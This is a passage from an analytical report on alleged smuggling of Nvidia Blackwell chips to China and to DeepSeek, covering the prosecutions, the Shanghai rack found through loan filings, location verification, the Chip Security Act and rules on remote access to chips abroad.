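Smaller US cases repeat parts of the pattern. In November 2025, prosecutors in Florida charged two US citizens and two Chinese nationals with conspiring to export Nvidia chips to China, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*. EconoTimes reported that the nominal buyer was a real-estate firm that had never completed a property deal. In March 2026, the department announced charges against Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English in *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*. The three allegedly tried to buy millions of dollars' worth of chips in California and send them to China through Thailand.

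A larger case followed on 1 October 2026. The Department of Justice, in *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), accuses Greg Lui, the owner of a technology company near Los Angeles, of sending servers to China with false paperwork. The servers allegedly went through Malaysia and Singapore, according to Uko's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* (2026). An FBI official said that Lui had allegedly sold the technology to the Chinese government, which suggests that DeepSeek was not the buyer.

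The clearest criminal case involving Blackwells is in Taiwan. EconoTimes reports that prosecutors in Keelung indicted nine people on 24 August 2026 over 130 servers with B300 chips, 74 of which allegedly reached China. If those 74 servers had the usual eight chips each, they held 592 Blackwells. These charges are also unproven, and the report doesn't name the customer.

The press has tied Singapore's case to DeepSeek more directly than any other. In February 2025, prosecutors there charged two Singaporeans and a Chinese national with fraud, accusing them of lying to server suppliers about who would ultimately use the servers. Singapore's law minister, K. Shanmugam, said that the servers came from Dell and Super Micro, may have contained Nvidia chips and had gone on to Malaysia. Investigators did not then know whether Malaysia was the final destination. Prosecutors put the value at $390 million.

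Local media connected the case to chips for DeepSeek, but the charges concerned false statements to suppliers. The alleged lies date from 2023 and 2024, so few, if any, of the chips could have been Blackwells. The case might fit the claim by The Information's sources that DeepSeek had been getting chips indirectly for two years. The court adjourned the case several times in 2025 while police sought information from abroad, and the charges were still untested that August.

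None of the US announcements names DeepSeek as a customer, and no one appears to have been charged specifically with supplying it. DeepSeek could still be among the unnamed Chinese customers in the Super Micro case, since the release gives almost no information about who they were.

### The rack in Shanghai

On 27 November 2026, Bloomberg reported, based on loan documents, that two Chinese companies had installed Blackwell hardware at a Shanghai data center, the Yangtze River Delta Project. One of the companies, Shanghai Shuoyao, had borrowed 96 million yuan (about $14 million) from Shanghai Innovation Bank and offered a GB300 NVL72 rack as security. The bank's filings to Chinese regulators that month included the rack's serial number, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026).

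The reporters entered the serial number into a public warranty database, which showed that the Taiwanese company Gigabyte had built the rack (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site*). This is better evidence than an anonymous source, because the number belongs to a real product and anyone with the filing can repeat the check. It is weaker evidence than seeing the rack, because serial numbers can be copied, as the Super Micro case shows, and a borrower can exaggerate what it owns. Still, a company would be taking a strange risk if it invented an illegal import to get a bank loan.

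The second company, Shanghai Kezhan, described a GB200 server at the same site when it borrowed 90 million yuan in late 2025 from a leasing firm owned by a Shanghai government agency. It also listed 32 servers with H200s. If Kezhan's description was accurate, Blackwell hardware was in Shanghai around the time The Information published its report.

Nobody has explained how the rack got there. Gigabyte declined to say who first bought it, citing company policy, and said it follows the law. Without the buyer's name, it is impossible to tell whether the rack spent time in a data center abroad, whether anyone inspected it there, or whether it crossed the border whole. Stan notes that such equipment often passes through several owners and smugglers often ship it first to a country without restrictions.

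The data center has ties to Alice Huang, who in 2023 founded Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power. Nvidia approved Megaspeed as a partner within four days of its creation, and the company became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). Megaspeed is under US investigation. Shuoyao described its relationship with Megaspeed as "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation". The filings don't show that Megaspeed bought the rack, and the reporting on them doesn't connect the site to DeepSeek.

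One rack is far fewer than the 30 or so that V4-Pro would have needed. Still, the discovery makes it more plausible that DeepSeek could have had such machines inside China, even though the smugglers reportedly prefer smaller servers.

### Chips on China Telecom's network

A month earlier, the Israeli security firm Lava said it had identified 32 B300 chips in the network of state-owned China Telecom. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, which relayed a report by The Information, adds that Lava could not tell where the chips were physically located.

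That gap is serious because a telecom company can connect equipment in other countries to its own network, so the chips may never have entered China. They would also fill only four eight-chip servers. The Shanghai filings are much stronger evidence that Blackwells have reached the country, because they list a building, a serial number and a manufacturer.

### Nvidia's statements about smuggling

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that "there's no evidence of any AI chip diversion". A letter to Nvidia from Senator Elizabeth Warren, which the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published on 1 June, cites Bloomberg reports of such remarks from 17 May and 20 November 2025. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) reports that Huang resigned on 12 November 2026 and returned on the 23rd.

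The timing of both remarks looks bad in hindsight. According to the indictment, the $510 million worth of Super Micro servers had gone to China in the weeks before the first. Huang may not have known about that, because the scheme was secret. The second remark is harder to defend, because the Justice Department announced the Florida arrests the same day.

Warren asked what records Nvidia's audit committee had seen to support the "no evidence" claim, and whether the committee had reviewed the company's checks on customers since the Super Micro indictment. The letter also cites Commerce Department guidance that a seller who goes ahead despite unexplained warning signs risks being treated as if it had known about the violation. That guidance is relevant to the claim that Nvidia should have known about DeepSeek's chips, but the letter contains no evidence about what Nvidia knew of any particular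 sale.

Huang's argument that Blackwell systems are too big to smuggle is unconvincing even for racks. The Business Times puts the weight of a GB300 rack at more than 1,500 kilograms, about the same as a car, and smugglers already move cars. They could also ship a rack in pieces, because its 72 chips sit in 18 removable trays of four. If the Shanghai filings are accurate, at least one rack has reached China.

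In October 2026, responding to the China Telecom story, Nvidia called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", acknowledging that some happens, as Huang later did before the Senate. Warren's letter cites a Financial Times report that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reached China illegally in about three months of 2025. Nvidia was taking in roughly $45 billion a quarter at the time, so the smuggled chips would have been equal to about 2% of its revenue. Culper Research, also cited in the letter, claimed that China still accounted for more than 20% of Nvidia's computing revenue in the company's 2026 financial year. But Culper is a short-seller, which profits if Nvidia's share price falls, and its figure includes sales through Southeast Asian intermediaries as well as smuggling.

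Even the smaller share would be more than enough for DeepSeek, since 3,000 B200s at grey-market prices would have cost less than a fifth of that $1 billion.

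## Where enforcement could catch the alleged route

Officials, sellers, inspectors and customs officers could each, in principle, have stopped the servers along the alleged route. Most of these people would have seen the hardware briefly, while it was still at the location stated in the paperwork.

### Before the servers leave

BIS can stop a sale in advance by refusing an export license. It may not have had that chance in 2025, when DeepSeek allegedly obtained its Blackwells, because a Malaysian or Thai company with no visible Chinese owner generally did not need a license. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have extended licensing worldwide, but the government never enforced it.

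Since 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has required a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because of the risk of diversion. Companies whose ultimate parent is American are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. Officials can now ask who is behind a buyer in Malaysia, but they still have to judge the answer largely from documents, and a well-made shell company can supply convincing ones. The exemption may also attract front companies, since several defendants in the US smuggling cases ran American firms.

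Nvidia and the server makers are supposed to check the buyer too. They can look at its owners, finances and planned site, and at whether its business could plausibly use so many chips. The new rule explicitly requires them to look for indirect Chinese ownership. A real-estate firm ordering AI servers, as in the Florida case, ought to worry a careful seller, but a company that has built a working data center looks much more like a normal customer.

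These checks add work for honest buyers. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at the server seller International Computer Concepts, said that Malaysian customers who had passed background checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance" (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The checks also don't work if the seller's own staff are part of the scheme, as prosecutors allege in the Super Micro case.

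On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced a chief compliance officer, who will report to both Jensen Huang and the board, and a team to assess the national security risk of its products and customers. The post was still vacant, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Three days after the announcement, senators from both parties questioned Huang about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Huang conceded at the hearing that smuggling takes place but maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026).

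### Inspection day and the months after

The server makers' inspectors would have seen a genuine site, so only a later visit could catch the scheme. BIS can audit foreign sites, and Nvidia says it does its own checks after shipment. But with enough warning, the smugglers could fill the empty hall with dummy servers, as the Super Micro defendants allegedly did.

The time between visits matters as much as the warning. Unemployment Labs assumed that DeepSeek trained V4-Pro in two to three months. If inspectors came once a year, smugglers could move the chips the week after a visit, and DeepSeek could finish training a model of that size before the next visit. The second visit might still lead to a prosecution, but it would be too late to prevent the training.

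### Customs, and use inside China

Customs would find nothing wrong at the first border, because the servers really are going to a data center in a permitted country. The best chance to catch the smuggling comes when the parts leave that country under a false description. An officer there would have to pick out a restricted circuit board among the ordinary computer parts that cross Southeast Asian borders all the time. US investigators seized GPU baseboards in Atlanta, but those were leaving the United States, where American agents could act directly.

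BIS has pressed other governments to look harder for evasion, though Chinese customs officers have no duty to enforce American rules. Under BIS's November rule, countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, tighter licensing and a lower status under the export controls.

Once the chips are running in China, US officials must rely mostly on intelligence, and outsiders must rely on traces such as the Shanghai loan filings or the fingerprints in published weights. This evidence all comes late, and DeepSeek could prevent outsiders from finding fingerprints in future models by withholding their weights.

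### How many chips get through

Nobody has a reliable count, and the available estimates measure different things. The larger, from Nanos, Patel and Sherman, is more than 1.5 gigawatts. An eight-chip server draws up to about 10 kilowatts with Hopper chips and about 14 with Blackwells, so 1.5 gigawatts would power roughly 840,000 to 1.2 million chips. The chip count would be lower if the estimate includes power for cooling.

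The Financial Times figure of $1 billion worth of chips in about three months of 2025 suggests a smaller trade. At the grey-market prices Digitimes reported, $1 billion would buy about 16,000 to 19,000 B200s, or at most 76,000 a year at the same rate. Both figures could be right, because the gigawatt figure covers chips accumulated over a longer period and the newspaper may have found only part of the trade. But the true total could easily be several times higher or lower than either figure implies.

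DeepSeek's alleged "several thousand" chips would be well under 1% of a million. An agency watching total sales to Southeast Asia could not expect to notice a diversion of that size, so it would have to track individual servers.

### Checking a chip's location from a distance

Location verification tries to do this without sending anyone to the site. A trusted server sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fiber travel at about 200,000 kilometers a second, and the message has to go out and back, so

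maximum distance = 200,000 km per second × round-trip time ÷ 2.

A reply within one millisecond means the chip is at most 100 kilometers away by fiber. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, the limit would be 150 kilometers. Over fiber, a chip in Shanghai would need at least 38 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore, about 3,800 kilometers away.

Busy networks and indirect cables can slow the reply but can't speed it up, so a quick reply proves that the device that answered is nearby. A slow reply proves very little about where the device is. To show that the right chip answered, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, a process called attestation.

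Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy of this method at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News. That is enough to tell Malaysia from Shanghai, but too coarse to tell neighboring data centers apart. The method also can't show who is using a chip, and a well-resourced adversary might fake a chip's location. Since nobody can speed up a signal, the adversary would presumably have to get the chip's key or tamper with the software, so that a machine near the trusted server could answer in the chip's place.

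It is much easier for smugglers to let the chip stop responding. A server can't respond if it is dismantled, disconnected or without power. If hundreds of servers at one site stopped reporting in the same week, that would be a strong warning, but someone would have to notice and visit the site quickly.

Nvidia's version, Fleet Intelligence, uses server data and signal delays to estimate where chips are, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia announced it in December 2025 as an optional tool. On 30 November 2026, the company said it would require neoclouds (companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use it. The records are used in BIS audits, and the tool covers more than 100,000 chips, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*.

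Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts, which chips it covers or what happens to a company that refuses. The attestation works on Blackwell and the later Vera Rubin chips, so it would work on the type of chip DeepSeek allegedly obtained. A more serious gap is that the requirement applies only to neoclouds. In the Super Micro case, the Southeast Asian buyer allegedly ordered servers as if for its own use, and a buyer like that would not count as a neocloud.

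### The Chip Security Act

Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would have the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" that can reveal illegal diversion for every exported advanced chip. The options include site inspections, company attestations and location signals from the chip, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The department would choose among them and could require just one.

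That choice would largely decide whether the law could catch the alleged route. An attestation from the company is little use if the company is a front for smugglers. Location signals would at least show that the servers had stopped reporting. The bill's audits are "periodic", and Rehman (2026), a blogger who claims no legal expertise, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that this word does not require them to be random or at short notice, so a buyer could prepare. Rehman compares this unfavorably with nuclear inspections. The criticism seems right, given what allegedly happened in the Super Micro case, though the wording doesn't prevent Commerce from ordering surprise visits.

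Rehman also compared the deadlines in the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 with those in the original bill.

| Step | May 2025 version | March 2026 version | Latest date if enacted in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exported chips must have a security mechanism | 180 days | 1 year | December 2027 |
| Rule on reporting possible diversion or tampering | 180 days | 1 year | December 2027 |
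| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years | December 2028 |
| Commerce requires stronger mechanisms | Mandatory | Optional, within 2 years of the assessment | December 2030 |

The reporting rule may matter more for the alleged route than the choice of mechanism. Companies would have to tell BIS when a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, after a reasonable time for repairs. They would therefore have to report a server that stopped responding and wasn't fixed in that time. The rule's usefulness depends on how long a "reasonable" time is, because dismantling and shipping a server might take only a few weeks.

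The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had said "yeah, of course we can do this" in technical discussions, but had never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment, Newsroom America reports.

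Foster has an interest in the bill and is the only named source for the conversation. But two weeks later Nvidia decided to make location software mandatory for some customers, which makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible in general. The industry's objection is stronger against mechanisms that must withstand a determined attacker, since nobody has shown that they can do so at scale. Foster plans a stricter bill under which an advanced GPU would need a license to operate, verified before the GPU could connect. If it worked, this would deal with chips that don't report their location better than tracking does, because a smuggled chip would be useless without a valid license.

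### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can avoid the whole route, including taking servers apart, by using chips that stay in another country. It sends its training data and program to a foreign data center over a network and gets back the finished weights. ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, reportedly arranged to use about 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia this way, roughly ten times the number DeepSeek allegedly smuggled.

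Until November 2026 this looked lawful as long as the company that owned the chips was not Chinese. That may be less clear than it seemed, because BIS's new rule makes assertions about the legal status of earlier arrangements. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls those assertions "significant but contestable".

The rule controls the chips rather than the network connection. An exporter needs a license if it knows the chips will go to a data center supplying a "significant" amount of computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. If a data center starts doing so later, the party making the change needs a license, even if it took no part in the original sale.

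"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. Nvidia lists Blackwell at 10,000 trillion operations a second with four-bit numbers, which gives 40,000 units a chip, so the threshold is about 300 chips. DeepSeek would have needed several times that for either version of V4. Splitting the work among smaller sites would do little to avoid the threshold, because the rule adds together data centers linked to share work, and training a large model requires fast links.

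Data centers that already supplied Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a license. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose which videos to show people, so ByteDance could use rented chips for that part of its business, but it could not train a large language model on them without a license.

BIS reviews license applications for remote access case by case, while applications to ship Blackwells to China face a presumption of denial. If officials approve many remote-access applications, renting will remain the easier way for a Chinese company to use Blackwells. If they refuse most of them, smuggled chips will become more valuable because Chinese companies will have lost their main legal alternative. Strict rules on renting therefore depend on better enforcement against smuggling.

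### Three bills in the defense package

Nvidia supports the new rule and wants Congress to give it a basis in law. The current bill for doing so is the AI OVERWATCH Act, sponsored by Republican Senator Jim Banks. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that the bill includes language on Chinese companies' remote access to foreign data centers, with the backing of Senator Dave McCormick.

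The act's main provision would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Congress would also have 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. For less advanced chips, the Commerce Department would first have to certify that the exports would not reduce US supply, violate existing controls or help unauthorized users gain remote access, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). The act would also forbid blanket approvals.

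The ban would change very little about the alleged route, since sending Blackwells to China without a license is already illegal. It would stop the president from changing the policy on his own, as Trump briefly suggested doing in August 2025. The Chip Security Act is much more relevant to smuggling. The third bill, the MATCH Act, would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment, which would affect how many chips China can make itself.

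Lawmakers are trying to pass all three bills as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the defense bill Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July 2026, senators prepared to add them to the Senate's version, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee had already advanced versions of all three (*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). In August, conservative groups including Heritage Action pressed House leaders to keep them (Chalfant, *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs*, 2026). By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defense bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026).

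Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the three measures on 3 December, shortly before questioning Huang. According to Faisal, Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed. As of 4 December, the final text was due within days, none of the three measures was law, and the deadlines in the Chip Security Act could still change. A similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, was dropped from the previous year's defense bill after Nvidia lobbied against it.

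### The argument over selling chips to China

The DeepSeek report also fed a dispute about which AI chips the United States should legally sell to China. After a US official said in February 2026 that DeepSeek had trained on Blackwells, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official under President Biden, told Reuters that Chinese companies were "brazenly violating" the controls. He concluded that they could not be trusted to follow license conditions that bar them from helping the Chinese military, and that selling them any AI chips was dangerous, ARY News reported.

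McGuire's argument depends on the smuggling claim. If DeepSeek rented its Blackwells abroad, it used a gap in the rules, which is poor evidence that it would break a license. Even if it did use smuggled chips, a licensed buyer would have a reason to comply, because the United States could cut off its supply. But McGuire is right that the license conditions would be hard to enforce. Location verification could show that an H200 was still in a Beijing data center, but not whether the army was using it.

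Huang and David Sacks, the White House AI czar, argued that sales to China make companies such as Huawei less eager to catch up with Nvidia and AMD. If Chinese developers can buy Nvidia chips, they have less reason to buy Huawei's or write software for them. DeepSeek reportedly returned to Nvidia after poor results on Huawei chips, which suggests that it still prefers American hardware and gives their argument some support.

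Saif Khan, another former National Security Council official, drew the opposite conclusion. He told Reuters that reliance on smuggled Blackwells showed China's "massive shortfall" of its own chips and why approved H200s would be "a lifeline". His argument doesn't depend on the smuggling claim, because a company that rents chips abroad may be just as short of them at home.

Khan's point seems stronger in the short term. At the Institute for Progress's ratio, three H200s do about as much training work as two Blackwells, so a large legal supply of H200s would relieve much of the shortage. Sacks and Huang's claim is about the longer term and is harder to test. DeepSeek's behavior is mixed evidence for it, since it gave Huawei early access to V4 and tested part of its software on Huawei's chips while it apparently had Blackwells to train on. The Chinese government was also pressing companies to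 buy local, and American sales would not necessarily change that.

The H200 policy has hardly tested either theory. Shipments were still stalled over the license conditions in February, and by December Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s to China, according to Faisal. Nvidia now says Congress and the administration should decide which chips, and how many, go to countries of concern.
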